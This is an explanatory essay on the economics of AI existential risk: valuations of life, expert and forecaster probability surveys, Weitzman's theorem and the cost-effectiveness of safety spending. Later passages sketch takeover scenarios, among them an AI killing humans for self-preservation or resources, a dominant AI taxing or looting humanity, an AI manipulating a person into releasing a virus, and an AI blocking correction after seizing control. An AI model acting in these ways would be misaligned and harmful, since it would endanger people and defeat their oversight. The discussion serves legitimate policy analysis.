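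The adjustment depends on how quickly the VSL rises with income. If it rises in proportion, a person with a tenth of the American income has a tenth of the American VSL. Studies that Martin and Pindyck cite find that a 1% increase in income raises the VSL by only 0.5% to 0.6%, so poorer people have a higher VSL relative to their income. Martin and Pindyck also cite earlier work showing that such a slow rise is inconsistent with a θ above 1, yet most economists who study catastrophes, including Jones, assume a θ of 2 or more.

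The table shows how much the choice among these alternatives changes the value of Shulman and Thornley's package. The package would lower the chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, saving 5 million lives on average, 181,500 of them American. In the table, each American life is worth $7 million and, for simplicity, everyone else has a tenth of the American income.

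| Lives counted | Value of a life outside the United States | Total before discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Americans only | not counted | $1.3 trillion |
| Everyone, in proportion to income | $0.7 million | $4.6 trillion |
| Everyone, with a slower fall (0.5% for each 1% of income) | $2.2 million | $11.9 trillion |
| Everyone, all lives equal | $7 million | $35 trillion |

Even the least generous way of counting foreigners makes the same project worth more than three times as much. Whether a national government should use any of the worldwide totals is a political question, but there is a precedent. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration included harm to foreigners in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide. One problem with valuing every life equally, at $7 million, is that the total is far more than people in poor countries could pay, so it reflects a judgement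 that their lives matter just as much rather than anyone's willingness to pay.

### The Covid benchmark

Jones opens his paper by comparing AI with Covid-19. The pandemic killed about 1.3 million Americans, and he puts the mortality rate at around 0.3%. To avoid infection, people cut back on work, travel and shopping, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so he suggests spending a similar amount to reduce it could be worthwhile.

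One problem is that 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions. The benefit the country got for its 4% was the deaths it prevented, and that number depends on how many people would have died without the precautions. Hall and colleagues used two early estimates of the death rate, 0.81% and 0.44%. If the first was right, the precautions saved about 0.5% of the population. If the second was right, they saved about 0.14%, and each life saved cost more than three times as much.

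Nobody chose the 4% by weighing costs against benefits, either. Part of it was self-protection, according to a model of epidemics whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The macroeconomics of pandemics* (2020). People who stay at home to avoid infection reduce deaths but deepen the recession. They still go out more than is best for society, because infected people don't fully consider the harm of spreading the virus. In that model, the best policy would have made the recession worse but saved about 600,000 American lives, so a country that left people to protect themselves would have spent too little.

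According to the same blog, cures and vaccines both save lives and raise GDP, so some of the lost output was damage from the disease. *Macroeconomic Outcomes and COVID-19* (Fernández-Villaverde and Jones, 2020), one of the two sources for Jones's 4%, found large differences between countries, with comparatively few deaths in South Korea, Japan, Germany and Norway. A single pair of American figures is therefore a poor guide to what safety costs.

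Jones admits there is "little sense" that the 4% was optimal, but in his conclusion he argues from the premise that "it made sense to spend around 4% of GDP" on the pandemic.

His second benchmark is the note by Hall and colleagues, who asked how much consumption Americans would give up for one year to avoid all the deaths from Covid. Their basic formula is:

α ≈ δ × v × LE

Here δ is the death rate, v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and LE is the number of years the victims would otherwise have lived. They took v to be 6, based on the Environmental Protection Agency's figure for the value of life, and estimated LE at 14.5 years because most victims were old. A death rate of 0.81% then gives 70.5% of a year's consumption, or 41% after correcting for falling marginal utility. A death rate of 0.44% gives 38%, or 28% after the correction.

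The result depends heavily on the inputs. For the same pandemic, other economists estimated $7.9 trillion, $12.4 trillion and $65 trillion, compared with the $6.1 trillion that Hall and colleagues got from their 41%. The largest estimate assumed 7.2 million American deaths, with each victim losing 50 years of life.

Jones cites the 28% as a share of GDP, but the original note gives it as a share of consumption, which is about 18% of GDP on his own figures for American consumption and GDP. The figure is also what people would pay to prevent every death from the virus, which no lockdown, mask or test could do. Comparing 28% with 4% therefore doesn't show that the country spent too little on Covid, and the 4% alone doesn't show that it spent the right amount.

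The comparison understates the case for spending on AI in one respect, because it counts deaths rather than years of life lost. A typical Covid victim lost 14.5 years, while the average American has about 40 left. Measured in years of life, Covid's 0.3% death rate is equivalent to a 0.11% chance of extinction, so a 1% risk of extinction from AI would be about nine times as bad as the pandemic, rather than three times.

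### A cost-benefit case for governments

The use of VSLs for such dangers predates the current worry about AI. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner argued from the value of life that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid several existential risks. Shulman and Thornley cite the book as a precedent. Their own work is closer to a budget proposal, with a list of measures, a price and an estimate of the benefit. They also stress that it needs no new principle, because presidents since Reagan have required American agencies to analyze the costs and benefits of major regulations.

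They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is 17% for the century or, if the risk is constant, 1.85% for a decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

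The measures they propose come to just under $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Federal pandemic defences, at the level of a 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion |
| A network to detect new pathogens in rivers and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
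| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

At $400 billion, the package costs $2.2 million for each American life it saves on average. Its benefit-cost ratio depends on the assumptions. The first four rows below use a VSL, and the last two use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a method from medicine that values each year of healthy life.

| Fall in risk (percentage points) | Value used | Discount rate | Benefit for each dollar |
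|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $7 million per life | 7% | $1.60 |
| 0.1 | $14.2 million per life | 7% | $3.30 |
| 0.5 | $7 million per life | 7% | $8.10 |
| 0.5 | $11.8 million per life | 3% | $20.10 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 per QALY | 7% | $1.03 |
| 0.1 | $50,000 per QALY | 7% | $0.52 |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate and say it makes the ratio "over 5", although their figures give about 8. They reject the $50,000 threshold, which American researchers often cite in studies of medical treatments, because it has no principled basis and nobody has updated it since the mid-1990s. But the package as a whole does not meet that threshold if it lowers the risk by only 0.1 points.

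A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade, and a cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter. To make the smaller cut plausible, they ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit what is known about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment clarifies their claim but doesn't provide evidence for it.

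The ratio also provides little evidence about AI, because about 94% of the money would go to biological defences and only 3% to AI. Shulman and Thornley argue that the biological measures would be worthwhile even if they only prevented pandemics like Covid, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. On that estimate, lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. Past pandemics give some idea of how often they occur, but no comparable record supports the AI measures.

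### Disasters that leave survivors

AI could also cause a disaster that most people survive, for instance by helping terrorists make a deadly virus. Shulman and Thornley's calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people. Martin and Pindyck developed a way to value that benefit. Earlier models of catastrophe mostly counted lost output, so a plague that killed millions but left the survivors' incomes unchanged would have counted for very little.

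They translate each death into a loss of consumption that would be equally bad. If a life is worth s times a person's lifetime consumption and a disaster kills a share φ of the population, the deaths are as bad as a lasting fall in everyone's consumption of:

1 − [1 + sφ(θ − 1)]^(1/(1 − θ))

Suppose an AI-designed virus kills 1% of Americans, or 3.4 million people. With s at its average of 7 and θ at 2, the formula gives 1 − 1/1.07, or 6.5%. The deaths would be as bad as a permanent 6.5% pay cut for the whole country, even if the survivors lost no income. Jones's value of life, about 4.5 times lifetime consumption, gives 4.3%. If the virus also permanently reduced the survivors' consumption by 5%, the combined loss with s at 7 would be about 11%, and an economist who looked only at output would miss more than half of it.

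A 10% chance of this disaster would cause 340,000 American deaths on average, the same number as a 0.1% chance of extinction. Anyone who values extinction by adding up VSLs should therefore be equally worried about both. People who doubt that AI could kill everyone may still find a 10% chance of the smaller disaster believable, and much of the cost-benefit argument would then still apply.

Martin and Pindyck find that people would give up about 10% of their consumption every year to eliminate the threat of natural pandemics, assuming that a pandemic arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. Lowering s from 7 to 3 roughly halves this figure. Around 40% of the amount people would give up is due to the separate risk of severe recessions. People who may become poorer have more reason to fear any further loss, so each threat raises the value of removing the other.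 Martin and Pindyck stress that the measures needed to eliminate the pandemic threat could cost far less than people would be willing to give up.

The same reasoning can also limit spending. Martin and Pindyck's slides *Death and Destruction* (2017) describe a society that faces five catastrophes, each worth averting on its own, but that may still do best to avert only three. Each sacrifice leaves people with less to live on, which makes the next one more painful, and once they have removed the worst dangers, they have less reason to pay for protection against the rest. This hardly matters for Shulman and Thornley's package, which costs about 0.13% of American GDP a year. But a country that spent 15.8% of its GDP on reducing AI risk, as in Jones's baseline, would have to apply a stricter test to the next project against nuclear war or pandemics than if that project were the only one available.

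## How likely catastrophe is, and what to do when nobody knows

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Economists who model AI risk therefore take their probabilities from people who have thought about the subject, and those people disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero.

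### What AI researchers answer

The figures that economists cite most come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied. Nearly all of them answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The results appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

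| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers don't fit together well. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Researchers were even less consistent about when advanced AI will arrive. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), their median date moved by more than 69 years when the question asked about the full automation of labour instead of machines that could do most human jobs.

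Only 15% of the researchers replied, so worried people may have been overrepresented. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this did not produce the median of 5%. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very capable machines. Activists therefore probably did not drive the result, but many of the answers came from people who had discussed the topic a few times at most.

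Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the questions were framed. In a separate study, researchers told people that the chance of being killed by lightning is 1 in 300,000, then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people given the usual prompt. Grace replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that somebody who believed in a 0.0001% chance would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her reply explains why 5% is probably not a careless error, but it doesn't show that people have stable beliefs about such small probabilities.

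The wording causes another problem for economists because it covers both extinction and disempowerment. Jones's model covers only extinction, and Grace thinks respondents may assign only a small part of their probability to that. If a fifth of the 5% refers to extinction, Jones should use 1%, before any adjustment for time.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or severe disempowerment, from 1,489 answers. About a tenth of the people contacted took part. The median is twice that for the general question in 2023, but the mean is only about two points higher. People like to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

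Individual researchers who speak publicly often give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates of about 50% with no time limit from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if nobody regulates or slows AI. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade a reasonable estimate but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

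Such statements are a poor guide to what experts think on average, because worried people have more reason to speak. The nonprofit Palisade Research, which published interviews with twelve current and former laboratory employees, concedes that it found them through its own contacts and that mostly people with something to say agreed to take part. The effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose average estimate of the risk was 50.5% before the speakers began.

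More estimates don't always add evidence either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collects estimates from 241 AI models and warns that these probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts.

### What forecasters answer

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute instead recruited 89 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier contests on questions such as elections and wars, and 80 experts on various dangers. Over several months, the participants forecast humanity's prospects, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) reported that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth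 of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

Debate did little to narrow the gap between the estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a longer exercise the institute ran with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Superforecasters have a better record than the experts on ordinary questions, but not on AI. In 2022 they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is only a weak reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of danger, because a forecaster can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that capable AI won't kill everyone. The institute's follow-up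 found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel several times a year. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The answers depend heavily on how fast AI advances.

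| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: equal or superior to the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity falls far short of extinction, so these figures are upper limits on the risk in Jones's model, but they are still informative about timing. Drawing a straight line between the dates gives a risk for the ten years from 2026 of about 2% in the rapid scenario and about a third of 1% in the slow one.

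### From a century to a decade

Jones's baseline covers ten years, while most of the estimates cover a century or have no time limit. If the danger is the same every year, a risk P over N years becomes a risk over ten years of:

1 − (1 − P)^(10/N)

| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Original estimate | Risk per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% |
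| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 3% by 2100 | 0.39% |
| AI researchers, 2023, median | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% in 100 years | 0.51% |
| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe | 10% in 100 years | 1.05% |
| AI researchers, 2023, mean | Extinction or disempowerment | 14.4% in 100 years | 1.5% |
| Hinton | Extinction | 10% in 10 years | 10% |

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is below about 0.24%, or below about 2.4% if the costs of all ten years are counted. The superforecasters' estimate is below both thresholds, and Hinton's is above both. Every other estimate in the table falls between the two, so whether it justifies any spending depends on whether all ten years of costs are counted. Halving the AI experts' estimate would put it below the lower threshold.

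But the assumption that the danger is the same every year may be wrong. In Jones's model, the danger comes only once, when AI arrives. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Somebody who accepts that date and a 5% risk for the century would place about half of the risk in the first 24 years, or roughly 1% per decade. Somebody who is sure that such machines will arrive within ten years would place all 5% in the coming decade, and even the corrected model would then justify very large spending. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about the budget because they expect it at different times.

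The choice of average also matters. The median is the typical respondent's view, but the expected number of deaths depends on the mean. If a government weights all answers equally, one person who says 90% adds as much to the mean as eighteen who say 5%, and the estimated risk for the century is 14.4%. Equal weighting is correct if each respondent is equally likely to be right, but bad if the highest answers come from people who misunderstood the question or know the least.

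### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecast needs some basis other than the forecaster's intuition. Insurers can use records of similar cases, and astronomers estimating the risk from an asteroid can use a well-tested theory of orbits. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither, because no earlier event resembles it closely and no theory predicts how a superintelligence would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published probabilities are guesses, and that writing them as numbers makes them look more reliable than they are.

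A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate to trust, because forecasters prove their skill on events that happen fairly often, and the danger here is rare or unprecedented. Waiting doesn't help much either, because survival is weak evidence and extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Suppose somebody gives the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05% per decade and Hinton's estimate of 10% each a 50% chance of being right. If humanity survives the next ten years, the chance that the lower estimate is right rises only to about 53%.

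In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be open to disproof by evidence. Some steps in a predicted catastrophe are easier to examine than its overall probability. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a clever AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, answers that the attempt would probably fail because making a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly. Experiments could show who is closer to the truth about that step, but they would not test the other routes to disaster.

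In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds or can measure them, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can't. A government that has to decide about superintelligence faces the second kind of problem, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Multiplying a guess at the odds of catastrophe by a value of life does not turn that uncertainty into measurable risk.

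The main reply is that a government can't avoid acting on a guess. AI Impacts argues that, in policy generally, a decision to rush or regulate a technology already rests on a guess about how harmful it will be. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and would remove a hundredth of the extinction risk over the next decade. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Ignoring discounting, the programme's benefits exceed its cost if the risk is above about 0.03%. A government that rejects it because nobody knows the probability is acting as if the risk were lower than that or the programme less effective.

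This reply is convincing for cheap measures. Even the superforecasters' 0.05% is enough to justify the programme, so a government would not need to decide whose estimate is right. The reply is much less convincing for spending several per cent of GDP, which is a good investment if the risk is 10% but a terrible one if it is 0.05%. The unreliability of the estimates is therefore a good reason not to fine-tune a huge budget, though a poor reason to spend nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a democratic government owes its citizens reasons they could accept, particularly if it wants to restrict what they do. They prefer policies that make sense whatever one believes about extinction, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

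Part of the dispute may become easier to settle, because some forecasts about AI can turn out visibly wrong within a few years. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event occurs, the panel gives a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. However, success at predicting accidents would not prove that anybody can predict extinction.

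### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Uncertainty can also be a reason to spend more. The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument of this kind about climate change, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people should give up today to have one more unit of consumption, for certain, in the future. If C is future consumption as a multiple of today's, the answer is:

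M = β × E[C^(−θ)]

Here β is the discount factor and E means the average over all possible futures. The term C^(−θ) is the value of the extra unit, which is higher when people are poorer. If risk aversion θ is 2, a unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth of its original level, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth.

Suppose economists know how widely outcomes vary around the average, and that the logarithm of consumption follows the normal bell curve. The probability of an outcome then falls so quickly as outcomes get worse that terrible ones hardly matter, and M is an ordinary number. But economists don't know how widely outcomes vary, and have to estimate it from a limited history, which may contain no catastrophe. When Weitzman allows for this uncertainty, the curve has a "fat tail", in which terrible outcomes are still rare but their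 probability falls only slowly as they get worse. The table shows the difference with invented probabilities.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Chance, thin tail | Adds to M | Chance, fat tail | Adds to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in a billion billion | almost nothing | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

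Each worse outcome adds less to the expected loss than the one before if the tail is thin, but more if the tail is fat. Since there is always a worse outcome to consider, a fat tail makes the expected loss unlimited. People should then be willing to give up almost anything now for a little more security in the future.

Weitzman did not believe that anybody would pay an infinite price. He set a minimum level of consumption and linked it to something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. This makes the price finite, but the price grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero. The answer therefore depends mostly on where the economist sets the minimum, and nobody has good evidence about that.

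William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He showed that the result requires two special assumptions: the tail is fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either fails, M is finite. He also thought the theorem had an absurd implication, that people would sacrifice nearly everything to avoid the remotest chance of losing all they have, which they don't do. The theorem also leaves out learning. If the climate turned out to be much more sensitive than expected, governments would see the early signs and could change course.

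Weitzman answered in 2011 that ruling out infinity does not remove the difficulty. An economist can get a finite number by cutting off the tail at some convenient point, but the number depends heavily on which point they choose.

Weitzman's theorem doesn't support unlimited spending on preventing AI extinction, unless the future could contain something much worse than death. In Jones's model, death is as bad for a person as losing about 180 years of consumption, and nothing is worse, so the possible loss is limited. The risk is limited too, because it can't exceed 100%. The value of removing the risk then depends only on its average. For example, removing a risk that is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% is worth the same as removing a risk known to be 1%.

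A milder version of his warning still applies. Somebody who is 95% sure that AI is harmless, but gives a 5% chance to a theory on which AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, should act on a risk of 1%. All of that risk comes from the theory they think is probably wrong. Nordhaus's point about learning is also weaker here than it was for the climate. Growiec and Prettner argue that people must give a very powerful AI the right goals at the first critical attempt, because a system that has taken control would not let them try again. If they are right, society can't rely on correcting its mistakes later. Nordhaus's reply would be stronger if AI became dangerous gradually and caused smaller disasters first, because people could learn from those.

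### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Some critics suspect that the whole argument depends on naming a disaster so large that even a minute chance of it seems to justify any expense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in a short dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for the victim's wallet and promises to return the next day with an astronomical reward. The victim doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until anyone who simply multiplies probabilities by values would hand over the wallet.

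A 1% risk of extinction is a poor example of Pascal's mugging. It is about the same as an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident, a risk people take seriously enough to wear seat belts. The mugger's argument also works only because he can increase the reward without limit, whereas the loss from extinction is limited if economists value each life at $10 million and count only people now alive.

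The worry is more serious when applied to the effect of spending than to the danger itself. The reduction in risk that would justify Shulman and Thornley's allowance for AI is tiny, about 1.5 in 100,000, but it is close to what Chevalier attributes to American asteroid defence. Governments routinely pay for safety measures that are very unlikely to save any particular person, but engineers have tested those measures and know roughly how many lives they save. If the AI figure is a guess, the main problem is that it could be a hundred times too high or too low. That problem comes from a lack of evidence and would remain even if the figure were larger.

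The calculation comes much closer to Pascal's mugging if it includes all the people who might ever live. The loss can then be trillions of lives or more, and even a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk would outweigh most other uses of public money. Most estimates of underinvestment avoid this by giving future generations little or no weight.

### Economists who think AI would spare us

Some economists doubt that a superintelligence would want to kill people. Gans observes that societies refuse to slow AI down because it is so valuable to them. He argues that people therefore have little reason to threaten the AI's existence, so it would have little reason to kill them to protect itself. On this view, extinction becomes a danger only once AI stops being economically useful to people.

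This argument has gaps. Companies retire useful AI models whenever they have better ones, so a particular system could be in danger even if people value AI in general. Gans also considers only one motive. Growiec and Prettner describe a conflict over energy and raw materials that would require no fear or hostility from the AI. Gans takes the risk seriously, but he expects malicious people with powerful AI to cause harm well before a superintelligence does, and he wants people to focus more on that threat.

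In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, Henry Thompson of the University of Mississippi makes a more detailed case. He assumes that the AI is far stronger than humans, gives no weight to their welfare and wants what they own. He then asks whether it would still gain from destroying them. He argues that if governments can punish the AI, it will trade. If they can't, but several AIs compete and people can move from one to another, each AI will limit what it takes to avoid driving them away. If one AI has a monopoly, it benefits from what its subjects produce, much as a settled dictator gains more from taxing farmers every year than from looting them once.

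Suppose the AI can seize everything now for a gain of S, after which people produce little and it gets only s each year. Alternatively, it can take a moderate T every year. If δ is the AI's discount factor, the value today of a gain one year away, it prefers taxation when:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S at 100, T at 20 and s at zero, the AI prefers taxation if δ is at least 0.8. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be very patient, so he thinks this condition will usually hold. Even if the AI has only one chance to take anything, he argues, people could refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it paid them in advance. The worst outcome occurs only if the AI cares little about the future and people can neither punish nor escape it. Safety researchers who try to make AI short-sighted, so that it won't seek power, could therefore make a powerful system more destructive.

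Even a patient AI, however, would prefer to seize everything now if it could invest the proceeds at a high enough return, which in the example means above 25% a year. Growiec and Prettner think an economy run by AI could grow nearly as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20% to 30% a year. That is close to the 25% threshold.

The more serious problem is with s, because Thompson assumes that the AI gets less after looting once people stop producing. But people also occupy land and use energy. If machines could make better use of both, s would be larger than T and the AI would never choose taxation. Thompson replies that people would keep a comparative advantage, so the AI would do better to leave simple work to them and use its own abilities elsewhere. That shows there is something to gain from trade, but not that human work would be worth more than the food, land and energy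 needed to keep people alive. Growiec and Prettner expect machines to undercut people on price eventually.

Even if Thompson is right, humanity's survival under a permanent AI autocrat would still be an existential catastrophe. His argument is a reason to assume a lower extinction risk in a model like Jones's, and to worry more about the outcomes that such a model leaves out.

Other economists doubt that AI will soon become powerful enough for any of this to matter. Growiec and Prettner note that economists often consider both the hopes and the fears hugely exaggerated. Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. He based the figure on the tasks that the AI tools of the early 2020s could take over and the costs they would save. We can therefore infer little from it about the far more capable systems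 that worry safety researchers.

### What interest rates reveal

Financial markets might seem to offer a better forecast than any survey, because investors lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) develop this idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. Transformative AI means AI able to do essentially all economically valuable work. People who expect it to make them much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect it to kill them. In both cases they save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates, the rates that remain after subtracting inflation. In a standard model:

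r = ρ + m + θg

The real interest rate r is the sum of ordinary impatience ρ, the yearly chance of extinction m, and expected growth g times risk aversion θ. Chow and colleagues find that real rates tend to be higher when and where people expect faster growth. When they first published their argument in early 2023, long-term American real rates were below 2%. This suggested to them that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, in the next few decades.

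Under the formula, interest rates give much stronger evidence about growth than about extinction. With θ at 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year would add 16 percentage points to interest rates, which is too large to overlook, while extinction risk has a far smaller effect.

| Extinction risk over ten years | Addition to the yearly interest rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 1.05 points |
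| 50% | 6.9 points |

Interest rates often move by a tenth of a point in a day, so they can't show whether investors believe in a 1% risk. They could perhaps rule out a widespread belief in Irving's 50%, if he meant the next ten years. For a risk between the two, a one-point increase in rates would be hard to separate from the effects of government borrowing, ageing populations and central-bank policy.

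Markets also probably wouldn't process information about extinction as well as they process news about a company's profits. An investor who bets on ordinary bad news collects the winnings when it arrives, but nobody can collect after extinction. People who expect extinction can gain only by spending more while they are alive, or by selling bonds before other investors come to agree with them. If only a few well-informed people expect it, their extra spending can't move interest rates much. Fear of AI might even lower rates, since workers who expect to lose their jobs have reason to save more.

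*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied bond prices and found that long-term interest rates tended to fall around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. In the standard model, this means that investors became less confident of rapid growth, less afraid of extinction, or both. The data can't show which, because expecting either a boom or a catastrophe raises interest rates.

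## Whether spending lowers the risk

A government that accepts that the risk of extinction is 1% still needs to know how much of that risk a given sum of money would remove. The premise that spending lowers the risk has less evidence behind it than any other in the argument. Growiec and Prettner call underinvestment "colossal" because, even on the lowest estimates among AI experts, their planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year if doing so were certain to eliminate the danger. Jones models the effect of spending, but with values of ξ and φ that he picked for illustration. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per month.

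### A programme of $30 billion a year

Suppose the United States spends $30 billion a year on mitigation for ten years, or about $880 per person in total. With each of 340 million American lives valued at $10 million, the programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points, or 1 in 11,000. That reduction would save 30,000 American lives on average. If costs and benefits are discounted at 7% a year and the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade, the required reduction rises to about 0.012 points.

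How demanding this is depends on the size of the danger.

| Extinction risk over the decade | Share the programme must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters) | 18% |
| 0.39% (AI experts, 2022) | 2.3% |
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 0.9% |
| 10% (Hinton) | 0.09% |

The programme needs to remove less than a hundredth of a 1% risk, but in Jones's baseline it fails to do so. Its $300 billion budget is about 1% of one year's American GDP. Under his risk function, spending that much lowers the risk by 0.0036 percentage points, around 40% of the reduction needed.

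Gan's model gives safety research a far larger effect. A month of research at a laboratory's usual pace removes 8.3% of all later hazard, which would lower a 1% risk by 0.083 percentage points, nine times what the programme must achieve in ten years. Gan derived the 8.3% from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters judged that strict safety rules would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated those rules as a twelve-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same fall. Gan describes the inputs as judgments, and Jones's are no better founded, so the gap between the two models mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the effect of safety research on risk.

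### How soon returns fall

Even unlimited spending might leave most of the risk in place, for instance if nobody can find a way to control a superintelligence. The first dollars might remove a lot or a little of the risk that money can reduce, and later dollars might be nearly as effective or have almost no effect.

In Jones's formula, a single parameter sets both how much the first dollars achieve and how quickly returns diminish. In his baseline, the first dollars achieve little, but returns halve only after society has spent a full year's GDP, about $29 trillion. Real research could easily follow the opposite pattern, with a few cheap and excellent ideas at first and very little from spending after that.

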